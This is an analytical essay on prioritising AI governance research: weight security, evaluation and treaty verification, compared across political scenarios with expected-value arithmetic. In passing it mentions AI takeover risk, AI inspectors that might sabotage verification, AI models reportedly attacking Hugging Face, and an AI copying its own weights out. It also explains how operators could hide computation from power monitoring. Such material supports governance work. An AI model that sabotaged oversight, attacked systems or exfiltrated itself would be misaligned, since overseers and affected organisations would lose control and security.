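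The square-root assumption favours small projects because it makes the first money spent on anything extremely productive. Some governance research needs a lot of money before it can produce much. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that one top-end AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that an ideal cluster for building verification prototypes would cost tens of millions. It also cites a RAND estimate of $37–50 million for a small data centre that could protect model weights against the most capable attackers. If each line of work produced nothing until it had 40% of the budget, an equal split would produce nothing. A small funder may therefore do better to fund one project adequately and leave other projects to other funders.

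The payoffs also have to be additive, and they may not be if one tool interferes with another. For example, very strong security could make inspections harder.

Within those limits, a field can be robust even if most of its projects are highly specialised. Not every verification team has to produce something useful in a race, as long as other teams are working on tools for one. Projects that are useful in several scenarios are still valuable, particularly if serving several purposes does little to reduce their quality.

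An individual researcher usually can't split time equally between three specialities and do them all well, so personal fit matters. If the three scenarios are equally likely, verification has an expected value of 4, compared with 5.33 for security or evaluation. Someone who would be a third more productive in verification should therefore be roughly indifferent, and a gifted cryptographer might be several times as productive there. At the less favourable odds of 20%, 50% and 30%, a researcher would need to be about 2.3 times as productive in verification as in security.

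Researchers should also consider how many people already work on a problem. If everyone used the same table and chose evaluation, the whole field would be vulnerable to a race, and later recruits would add little. The Institute for Progress writes that, even by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. If evaluation had nine times as many researchers, and returns grew with the square root of the number of researchers, one more person in evaluation would add a third as much, relative to the field's payoff, as one more in verification. If the scenarios were equally likely, a new recruit to verification would then do more than twice as much good as a new recruit to evaluation, although evaluation has the higher payoff in the table.

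### Weighting scenarios by leverage

Some people reject attempts to cover every scenario and concentrate on those where their own work would change the outcome most. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario occurs. It treats the scenario's probability separately and recommends considering both.

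Leverage used in this way is already part of expected value, because a tool's benefit is measured against what would have happened without it. It becomes a separate rule only if people ignore how likely each scenario is. The largest payoff in the invented table is 10, for verification under cooperation, so someone who considered only leverage would choose verification however unlikely cooperation was. If cooperation had a 10% probability and the remaining 90% were split evenly across the other scenarios, verification would have an expected value of 1.9, compared with 5.8 for security.

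Greenblatt takes both quantities into account when he recommends work aimed at Plans C and D, in which a leading AI company makes some effort on safety without much help from governments. Plans A and E seem less attractive given his risk estimates. Under Plan A, the risk of an AI takeover is 7%, so more safety work could reduce it by at most seven percentage points. Under Plan E, the risk is 75%, which leaves far more to gain, but almost nobody would put the results into practice. Under Plans C and D, the risk is still substantial, and at least a few people inside the company are looking for methods they can use.

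This reasoning fits safety research inside companies better than it fits governance research. A verification tool might do little to reduce the 7% risk that remains under Plan A, yet lower the overall risk by making Plan A possible or keeping it from collapsing. Suppose Plan D has a 40% chance of occurring (an invented figure) and a new company safeguard reduces the risk of takeover under Plan D by one percentage point. The overall risk then falls by 0.4 points. By Greenblatt's estimates, verification research would achieve the same reduction if it moved about 0.6 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A. Nobody can currently measure either effect well enough to say which is more realistic, so it's unclear whether Greenblatt's recommendation holds for governance tools.

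Leverage also depends on who does the work. Forethought compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, because society would have had longer to prepare for other problems, including extreme concentrations of power. A person who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to reduce it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to have the same impact.

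Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because new organisations can't absorb tens of billions of dollars quickly. Two people with the same beliefs about the future could therefore reasonably prepare for different scenarios. But Forethought calls the work a rough research note and has limited confidence in its methods. Its estimates also depend on contestable judgements, such as how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it.

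### Breadth-first plans and playbooks

Another argument for variety is that fewer things have to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* contrasts depth-first plans with breadth-first ones. A depth-first plan is a sequence of steps that each work only under certain conditions, so the whole plan fails if one condition is false. A breadth-first plan contains several actions that depend on different conditions, so some can succeed even if others fail.

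The post's main example is the safety plan that Google published in April 2025. The post identifies eight conditions on which the plan depends, and says there are many more. For example, AI capabilities must improve at a fairly predictable pace, and tests must detect dangerous capabilities where they exist. Google must also be willing to use enough computing power for safety, even when other uses would be more profitable. If there were exactly eight conditions, each independent and 90% likely to hold, all of them would hold only 43% of the time. By contrast, a plan that needed just one of three independent actions to succeed, each with a 50% chance, would succeed 87.5% of the time.

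Real conditions are rarely independent. For example, three verification methods that all need inspectors inside data centres would fail together if a government refused to admit the inspectors. According to a footnote in the post, a count of conditions is only a rough guide. Google's plan also has some breadth already, because Google wants to train models not to pursue harmful goals and, separately, to limit the damage if that training fails.

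The post argues that the first few branches of a plan matter most because they cover the most probability. For governance research, those branches are broad political differences, such as whether the US and China have an agreement. Preparing for a future without a treaty would broaden a plan more than preparing for several versions of the same treaty. The post calls Barnett and Scher's report, which has four scenarios, the broadest published plan.

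Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and writer on AI risk, questions the need for a single plan in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*. He thinks people need a plan when doing nothing means certain failure, as with starting a company, but that humanity has a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without much further progress. He therefore prefers a "playbook" of helpful interventions. He lists four: research on aligning AI with human intentions, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies that succeed commercially, and information security. For each, he asks what a small improvement could achieve and whether a very large success could make up for failures in the other three.

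The disagreement is partly about how interventions combine. Suppose there are three, each with a 30% chance of succeeding, and a new project raises one of those chances to 40%. If any one success is enough, the overall chance of a good outcome rises by 4.9 percentage points. If all three must succeed, it rises by only 0.9 points. A playbook is therefore most attractive to people who think a single success can matter on its own. People have more reason to want a coordinated plan if they think humanity will fail unless several unlikely things happen together.

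Security, evaluation and verification research can each do some good without the others, so a funder can safely spread money across all three. But a single verification system may need tamper-proof devices, a way to repeat computations exactly and a guarantee that there are no hidden data centres. If any of these is missing, the others may be nearly useless, so anyone funding a verification programme needs to check that somebody is building every essential part.

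### The "low-regret" test

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools needed for pacing, meaning deliberate limits on the speed of frontier AI development and especially of AI research done by AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, responded with measures that they think are worth taking even though they aren't sure pacing would do more good than harm. Their full report for the Institute for Progress sets five criteria for such measures:

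- They should target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They should slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and the risks that come with it prove unlikely.
- They should not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
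- They should not create a new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The third criterion, which is closest to the idea of regret, concerns what would happen if the government prepared for a danger that never came. Better cybersecurity easily meets this criterion, because it would also protect hospitals and power grids from today's attackers.

However, a low-cost measure can still have high regret in Savage's sense, which compares each choice with the best alternative. A cheap measure that takes the place of one worth six units more has a regret of six. The 23 recommendations would compete for money, technical staff and time in Congress, so somebody still has to rank them, even if each is cheap.

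The criteria also cover uncertainty about the risk but not changes in politics. A measure that is worthwhile even if AI research never becomes fully automated can still become useless after an election or if talks with China collapse. The table gives a rough assessment of four of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | If the risks prove small | If politics changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger cybersecurity | Still protects against ordinary attacks | Useful in all three scenarios |
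| A consortium to develop verification technology | Much of the spending may bring little benefit | Less useful without US–China talks, though companies could check agreements among themselves |
| A larger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body | Still gives officials a better understanding of AI | Depends on a government that keeps the centre and listens to it |
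| Tighter controls on chip-making equipment | Still extends the US lead | Useful in a race, but could either encourage or discourage an agreement with China |

The recommendations as a whole would hold up better under political change than the criteria require. Chip controls, the protection of model weights and intelligence on foreign data centres would be useful in a race. Transparency laws and a stronger CAISI would support domestic regulation. Joint guidelines with China and verification research would help prepare for cooperation. The Institute for Progress also suggests that philanthropists could run the verification consortium without the government, although it thinks government involvement will probably be crucial. It wants two research agencies to run separate programmes as "multiple parallel bets".

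A test for political change should therefore assess the whole set of measures, so that it doesn't reject specialised ones simply because they work only in a particular future. It should also look for measures that would fail together. Seven of the 23 recommendations mention CAISI in their headings. Suppose, as a simplification, that all seven depended entirely on the centre and that a future government had a 20% chance of closing it. The chance of all seven failing at once would then be 20%. If they depended on seven separate bodies, each with an independent 20% risk of closure, the expected number of failures would still be 1.4, but the chance of losing all seven would be about 1 in 78,000.

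## Verification of AI agreements: its value with and without a treaty

Verifying an AI agreement requires checking whether a data centre's chips did the work its operator declared, and whether the operator has undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists six largely independent sources of evidence. Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The human sources need little new technology, but it's unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many insiders know about a violation and how loyal they are.

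Most of the technical research is about hardware. Suppose two countries agree not to train a model above a certain size without declaring the training run and letting the other side check it. The check could follow these steps.

### Checking an agreement step by step

Each operator declares how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors can visit to count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. MIRI thinks countries could do this almost immediately, but inspectors would need access to the buildings and would see a lot inside.

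Chips can also prove their location remotely. Several servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The reply reveals very little else. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and a well-resourced attacker could extract the key from current chips and use it to fake a location.

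Neither method finds chips that nobody has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites counts by Epoch AI, a research institute, of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to their owners, but had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large facilities, so a determined search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because very few companies can make them. Finding existing chips becomes intractable as the hidden sites get smaller.

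Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the chips are doing. A power meter is attractive because it does not record the model, code or data, and the operator cannot change its readings with software. However, the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of computation. An operator could run its declared work more efficiently than inspectors expect and use the energy it saves for hidden work. If the chips have enough free time, the most it can hide is

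hidden operations = spare energy ÷ energy per hidden operation

where the spare energy is the gap between the most and the least that the declared work and the overheads could need. For example, if the declared work needs between 80 and 100 units of energy and the overheads between 10 and 12, the operator could divert up to 22 units. If inspectors re-run the work and find that it needs between 98 and 100 units, the gap shrinks to 4.

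*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the real ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. With the strictest additional checks, including re-running the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. If that held for a data centre with 100,000 chips, the operator could still hide the work of 5,900 chips.

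Electrical measurements may be better at identifying the type of work than the amount. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current in a chip while it was idle or running a model for users, and fitted a detector to those recordings. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate detectors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the detectors' results. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. The detector can also miss forbidden work without warning if the operator corrupts the recordings of permitted work used to fit it.

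Network taps provide more specific evidence. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway device that gives inspectors fingerprints of the traffic. Once inspectors hold these, the operator cannot change its account of the traffic. The operator can also watch the cable that carries the fingerprints and confirm that inspectors receive nothing else. A tap at the edge of the data centre makes the results of hidden work hard to smuggle out, but it does not prevent the work itself. Network equipment could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data, which would hinder large training runs. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits relatively promising in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

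Re-running a sample of the declared work shows whether the operator described that sample correctly. Getting an exact match is difficult because AI chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. If inspectors accept small differences, the operator may be able to hide information in them. A re-run also exposes the operator's code, data and weights unless it takes place somewhere that protects them. The Institute for Progress calls these re-runs "spot checks" and counts them among technologies that are not yet mature.

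Some chips can provide evidence of what they are running. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected environment that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The chip signs a statement of which software is running there, and the other party checks the signature before sending any data. This can show that an approved program processed particular data while disclosing only the result. Recent Nvidia chips already have this feature. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that nobody can verify the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The report estimates that new chip features would take several years to spread, while devices outside the chips might take only months of focused work.

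The two countries still need somewhere to run the checks. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both would build, guard and inspect. The operator would bring its data there, show that the fingerprints match, and let approved tests run on it. Inspectors would learn whether the work followed the rules. The operator would not see the tests, which could also contain secrets, such as knowledge about biological weapons. The idea is at an early stage, and they still list a roadmap for such a data centre among the research needs.

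An AI system could then do the inspecting. The Institute for Progress describes a trusted model that looks through sensitive information, reports something like "the agreement was not breached", and has its memory wiped. Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but answers to 1,000 different questions could reveal up to 1,000 bits, so the agreement would also have to limit the questions. The reliability of the answers also depends on the model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) warns that AI reviewers of code might lack the necessary skills, fall for tricks or even sabotage verification. There is little evidence so far that the approach works. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on arms control and AI, cites work that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but notes that this does not show the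 approach would work across a whole agreement against a rival state.

Harack and colleagues rated what countries could verify at the time of the report, and what they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
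| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The ratings assume that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that algorithms may improve quickly. Even so, the "yes" for data centres is more convincing for sites inspectors know about than for hidden ones, because hidden sites quickly become harder to find as they get smaller.

### Rules on research are harder to check

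A limit on large training runs would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which let developers achieve more with the same chips. In a paper from the workshop in Seoul, Scher therefore considers how countries could verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research, and lists 28 mechanisms. Eight target secret projects, twelve target known AI organisations, five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models, algorithms and data from spreading. Several of the 28 are preventive measures that would raise confidence in an agreement without verifying anything directly.

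The main difficulty is that some research needs very little computing capacity. Scher cites an analysis of two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind them with less computing capacity than eight high-end chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually need big clusters to test their ideas. Inspectors could review the code that runs on those big clusters and look for undeclared methods.

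For now, secret projects also need skilled people, and Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might notice if some of them disappeared to join one. If AI systems learn to do the research, a violator would need only chips and a capable model. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy such a ban would be to verify.

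Whistleblower programmes, interviews and signed statements of compliance would be easy to introduce, while most checks on how chips are used need substantial research first. Many of Scher's precedents come from domestic law. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, US nuclear power plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. By contrast, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to demand inspections at short notice, but none has ever used it.

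### Who would use verification without a treaty

Those precedents suggest that verification is useful beyond cooperation between states, with which it is usually associated. Regulators, companies and customers also need to check claims by people they do not fully trust.

Domestic regulators are the most obvious users. MIRI notes that many verification tools could help them enforce AI laws, though some would be excessive because companies are usually less willing than rival states to break the rules. A regulator could use confidential computing to examine a model or its training data without taking a copy. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*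 (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US government's CAISI began working with OpenMined on confidential evaluations in March 2026.

Laws may also create a market for private inspectors. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California has passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. It also describes an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, into a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paid for the $400,000 of AI services used in the inquiry. A certified verifier could face the same conflict of interest, and better sensors would not remove it. But tamper-evident records would make a verifier less dependent on what the company chooses to show.

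Companies could also verify agreements with each other. The Institute for Progress gives the example of a promise not to train frontier models on research into making viruses more dangerous. Each company might leave this research out if it knew its competitors had done the same, but none would want to show a competitor its training data. Confidential checks would let them keep the promise without having to trust each other.

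Under export controls, location checks could help detect smuggled chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the US could sell chips to more countries if it could also check that buyers were not using them for forbidden military work. Such checks would be useful even in a race, but the buyer's government would have to accept foreign monitoring equipment in its data centres. Without a way for both sides to inspect that equipment, a rival might refuse the chips or look for other suppliers.

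The largest commercial use is probably protecting customer privacy. A hospital or bank can use confidential computing to check what software will handle its data before sending it. This is harder with AI agents, which often need to pass information to outside services. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) addresses this problem and mentions an OpenAI system, Private Safety Processing, which automatically reviews private data and passes on only a limited set of safety signals. This is close to an AI inspector, although OpenAI built it for its own service and not for use between rivals.

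Cloud companies already meter chip-hours, power draw and network use for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from similar measurements. Kimpson cites others that did slightly better, but their detection rates sometimes fell below 50% when operators disguised the work. Such a classifier may be good enough for a cloud company to notice unusual activity but inadequate for verifying a treaty.

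| Component | Uses without a treaty | What a treaty adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Export controls | A nearly complete count of a rival's chips |
| Power and network metering | Checks on rented chips and on companies' reports to regulators | Devices that both rivals have inspected |
| Re-running samples | Audits of training records | Resistance to code that a state designs to deceive the check |
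| Confidential computing | Customer privacy, tests of private models | Protection against a state with physical access to the chips |
| Neutral data centre | Few, because companies could use an independent auditor's facility | Joint construction and guarding by rivals |
| AI inspector | Safety reviews of private data, agreements between companies | A model that both rivals trust |

The right-hand column contains most of the work that needs cooperation between states. The methods for re-running AI workloads, testing private models and classifying measurements can be used for work in both columns, so the value of researching them depends less on whether there is a treaty.

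These uses also change the earlier comparison between lines of work. In the invented payoff table, verification scored 10 under cooperation, 0 in a race and 2 under regulation. Suppose export controls and domestic audits raise the race score to 2 and the regulation score to 5. If the scenarios are equally likely, the expected value of verification rises from 4 to 5.67, slightly more than the 5.33 for weight security or evaluation. At odds of 20% for cooperation, 50% for a race and 30% for regulation, it rises from 2.6 to 4.5, still the lowest of the three.

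However, a funder should count only benefits that would not have happened without the grant. Chipmakers have reason to improve confidential computing because customers pay for it, so a grant that speeds up this work slightly may achieve little, even if the technology becomes very important. Governance research probably adds more when it focuses on methods that have few or poor customers, such as exact re-runs or audits that small nonprofits can carry out.

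### Can verification create the will to agree?

Daley argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects to win a race and keep its lead would gain little from proof that its rival has stopped. Harack and colleagues accept that their proposals require political will, but think verification can make an agreement possible between countries that want one but fear being cheated.

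Both claims can be true. Suppose a country values an agreement that both sides keep at K, no agreement at N, and an agreement that the rival secretly breaks at L. If d is the chance that the rival cheats without being caught, the country should accept the agreement when

(1 − d) × K + d × L > N

If K is 6, N is 2 and L is −10, the country should accept the agreement whenever d is below 25%. Verification that cuts d from 40% to 10% would therefore make the agreement worth accepting. But a country that expects to win the race might put N at 8. Verification could not then make the agreement worth accepting, because even perfect compliance is worth only 6.

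Daley also argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. The same analysis that detects a forbidden training run can reveal how a company organises its research or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. In the example, if inspections expose secrets worth 5, the value of an agreement that both sides keep falls from 6 to 1, which is worse than no agreement. Countries restrict access because they fear this exposure. Domestic opponents can then point to the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which would expose more.

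His proposed remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring devices should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work for frontier AI against a hostile state. He also suggests a more modest agreement, in which the rivals warn each other about large training runs but do not limit them. That requires less shared interest than a cap on AI capabilities, but countries that expect a decisive lead would still have reason to refuse.

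This objection matters less for uses without a treaty. A regulator can require verification by law, and a customer can refuse to buy without it, so neither has to persuade a rival state.

### Is commercial verification good enough for states?

If companies develop most verification technology for ordinary customers, it may be too weak for a treaty. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it would be unwise to rely on current versions against a determined attack by the US or China. A cloud customer mainly worries about a curious or careless provider, while a treaty partner has to worry about an operator that owns the building, controls the chips and can spend years looking for weaknesses.

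One reply is to combine methods that fail in different ways. Harack and colleagues suggest running confidential computing alongside network devices that do not depend on the chips' own security. Cankaya and colleagues go further and avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. Commercial versions would still be a useful starting point, because engineers could find faults in them before governments needed to rely on them. But few customers attack their own equipment, so a product's record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how it would perform against a state.

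Verification tools built for commercial use therefore only partly carry over to treaties. Software for testing models privately may need only modest changes. Secure enclosures, joint hardware inspections and a neutral data centre would need separate development, with little funding from the commercial market.

### The danger of surveillance

Scher lists political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance among the main risks of the 28 mechanisms. The risk varies greatly between them. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, whereas a system that monitors how people use AI models may have to read their questions and the answers. The mechanisms also include monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations.

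*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends limiting verification to the use of thousands of chips for months at a time, which would leave ordinary users and small companies alone. It also recommends using technology that keeps data confidential and, if a monitoring device can also shut chips down, requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

The limit on scale works well for rules on large training runs, but it conflicts with a research ban. If researchers can develop important ideas on eight chips, a government enforcing the ban has a reason to watch much smaller computers and the people who use them. A funder worried about surveillance could therefore support checks on large training runs without supporting every method for policing research.

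Without a treaty, hidden functions in chip-monitoring devices may be more likely to go unnoticed. Under a treaty, rival governments have a strong incentive to inspect each other's devices for them. When a single government requires monitoring at home, courts, journalists and companies have to provide that scrutiny, and in some countries they can't. Chip monitoring is valuable across political futures because it is flexible, which also makes it useful to governments that want to abuse it.

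### The proposed AI Verification Consortium

The Institute for Progress argues that no organisation currently has the job of making sure verification technology is ready when somebody needs it. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI and the AI industry would lead together. The consortium would decide what companies and governments need to verify, set deadlines, award grants and advise diplomats. It would also coordinate three projects:

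- Shared test sites would give engineers access to advanced AI hardware, including permission to tamper with it and break it.
- Prizes would reward solutions to well-defined problems, such as identifying a type of work from power measurements. In a larger contest, teams would run small clusters under mock agreements and win money for cheating undetected or for catching others.
- A pilot data centre would show whether the separate components can work together on real AI workloads at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies and other experts would try to defeat it.

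Separately, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, would develop complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the underlying science. The pilot data centre and the test sites could support commercial services and domestic audits as well as a treaty. The contest would be especially useful for addressing the gap between commercial and state-level security, because it would pay skilled people to attack the systems.

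By December 2026, there was no clear public sign that any part of this programme had been funded or started. CAISI's work with OpenMined is related, but it predates the Institute for Progress's proposal. Money is an obvious obstacle. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, while the Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need close to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment that would have provided it. The hardware for an ideal test cluster could cost more than CAISI's 2026 budget, so the centre could not build one without a large increase or donations from companies and philanthropists.

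## Protecting model weights and monitoring rivals: value in a race and outside it

Protecting model weights and monitoring rivals are useful both in a race and outside it. Thieves would still want valuable models under a treaty or a domestic law, and states that had just signed an agreement would still want to look for hidden data centres. People tend to link both kinds of work to a race because neither needs a rival's consent, which is scarce in a race. A company can protect its own models without asking anyone abroad, and a government can photograph a rival's data centres from orbit, whereas treaty verification usually needs the consent of the country under inspection.

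### What the five security levels mean

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the five security levels, also gives an idea of how much a thief could save. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief could also ignore the developer's usage rules and avoid its monitoring.

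RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined each level by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, records of who had access |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, tests by outside experts |
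| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

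The levels cover only theft of the weights, so a company could reach a high level and still be open to some kinds of sabotage, such as an intruder corrupting a training run or cutting the power. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another. However well a company guards the main copy of the weights, an intruder could steal a forgotten copy from a poorly protected server.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

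AI companies' security is probably well below level 5, the highest level. The Institute for Progress wrote in 2026 that the companies can't currently stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights, which would put them below level 5 and probably below level 4. In *Security*, an undated talk, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, although she expected this to become less common. A company that allowed such storage would fail level 2.

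Official guidance is unfinished too. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to write guidelines for reaching levels 4 and 5, in line with the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It also wants the government to build a secure prototype, and cites a RAND estimate that a full-scale version would cost $277–345 million. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is voluntary. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but that does not commit either company to adopting it.

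### Why the highest level takes years

In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible for the time being and expected some of the necessary work to take years. Buildings are one reason, because the draft standard requires rooms that hold sensitive systems to have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, with shielding that stops radio signals from escaping. Builders should include the shielding from the start.

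Chips are harder for an AI company to change, because another company usually designs them. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of this protection depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs are not meant to withstand physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop, so AI companies have to request them early in a chip's development.

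Other requirements change how people work. At least two fully cleared people must be in the secure areas at all times, and nobody may write and run code interactively next to the weights. Some of the work also can't be scheduled reliably. For example, training data from outside may contain hidden attacks, and no known method detects them dependably when the attacker is sophisticated.

Limiting the rate of outgoing data is one of the simpler measures, but it has a large effect. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave. That rate would still allow around 20,000 words of text a second, enough for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. The limit would also block most of the traffic between distant data centres that train a model together. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that such sites might have to exchange encrypted disks once a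 day, and acknowledge that such training may be infeasible.

Companies have little commercial reason to adopt this much security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, argues that each extra layer of protection costs more than the last, while much of the benefit goes to society. It therefore calls for government co-funding, guaranteed purchases or shared facilities.

### Weight security in a race, under regulation and under an agreement

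In a race, securing model weights protects the leader's advantage. The Institute for Progress puts the US lead over China in AI capabilities at about eight months, and a single theft could erase it. A model that could automate AI research would be an especially attractive target, because the thief could use it to develop better models.

But a race can make companies less willing to adopt strong security. A company that moves to level 5 alone slows its own research while its competitors carry on. Regulation removes part of this problem by imposing the same requirement on every company. Suppose strong security is worth 20 in a race but has a 20% chance of adoption, while under regulation it is worth 10 and has a 60% chance. The expected benefit is then 4 in a race and 6 under regulation, even though theft does more damage in a race.

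A regulator could require a particular security level once a model reached a certain capability. It would first need to turn the levels into testable rules, because RAND offers them as rough benchmarks, not a compliance regime. The draft standard is closer to what a regulator needs, since Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to an existing US government catalogue of security controls. The rule would still apply only to companies in the regulator's country, so a comparable model could be stolen from a foreign developer with weak security.

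Under an international agreement, theft of model weights could undo a limit even if every member was keeping to it. Barnett and Scher point out that other countries would find it much harder to notice a small amount of extra training on an existing model than a very large training run. Someone with stolen weights might need only the extra training, so the violation could be too small for inspectors to find. The thief also need not belong to a country that signed the agreement.

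Weight security alone would not be enough for such an agreement. A country with enough chips could train its own model if it learned the algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. Another RAND report proposes five levels for protecting these insights, which are much harder to contain than a file of weights because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories.

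Many defences against foreign spies would also stop an AI system that tried to copy its own weights out of the company, a benefit that hardly depends on politics. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet include measures designed specifically for this threat. The Institute for Progress suggests testing risky models inside a secure cluster, and argues that this would have offered better protection against incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

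### Open models and distillation

Guarding a model's weights is pointless once its developer publishes them, and nearly pointless once someone else publishes an equally capable model. According to the Institute for Progress, Chinese models and open-weight models have historically trailed the frontier by about eight months. At that lag, preventing the theft of a frontier model three months after its completion would delay the thief's access to similar capabilities by roughly five months.

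A lead of five or eight months can still be useful. The Institute for Progress reports that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling about every five months, and at that rate they would triple in eight. Defenders with early access to a model could use the time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had anything comparable. Each new frontier model starts with a new lead, so the benefit recurs. But a funder who expects weight security to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation permanently will overestimate its value, unless open releases stop or the capability proves unusually hard to reproduce.

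Rivals can shorten the interval without stealing the weights. In distillation, a company asks a competitor's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. RAND lists this as a line of attack, and its third security level includes a limit on how many requests one account can make. However, a company that sells access to a model has to give customers its answers, and a determined rival can open many accounts.

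The Institute for Progress cites a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the US lead. If that is right, the lead would grow from eight months to about fifteen, and preventing a theft would become almost twice as valuable. The industry wants help against distillation, so its estimate may be too high.

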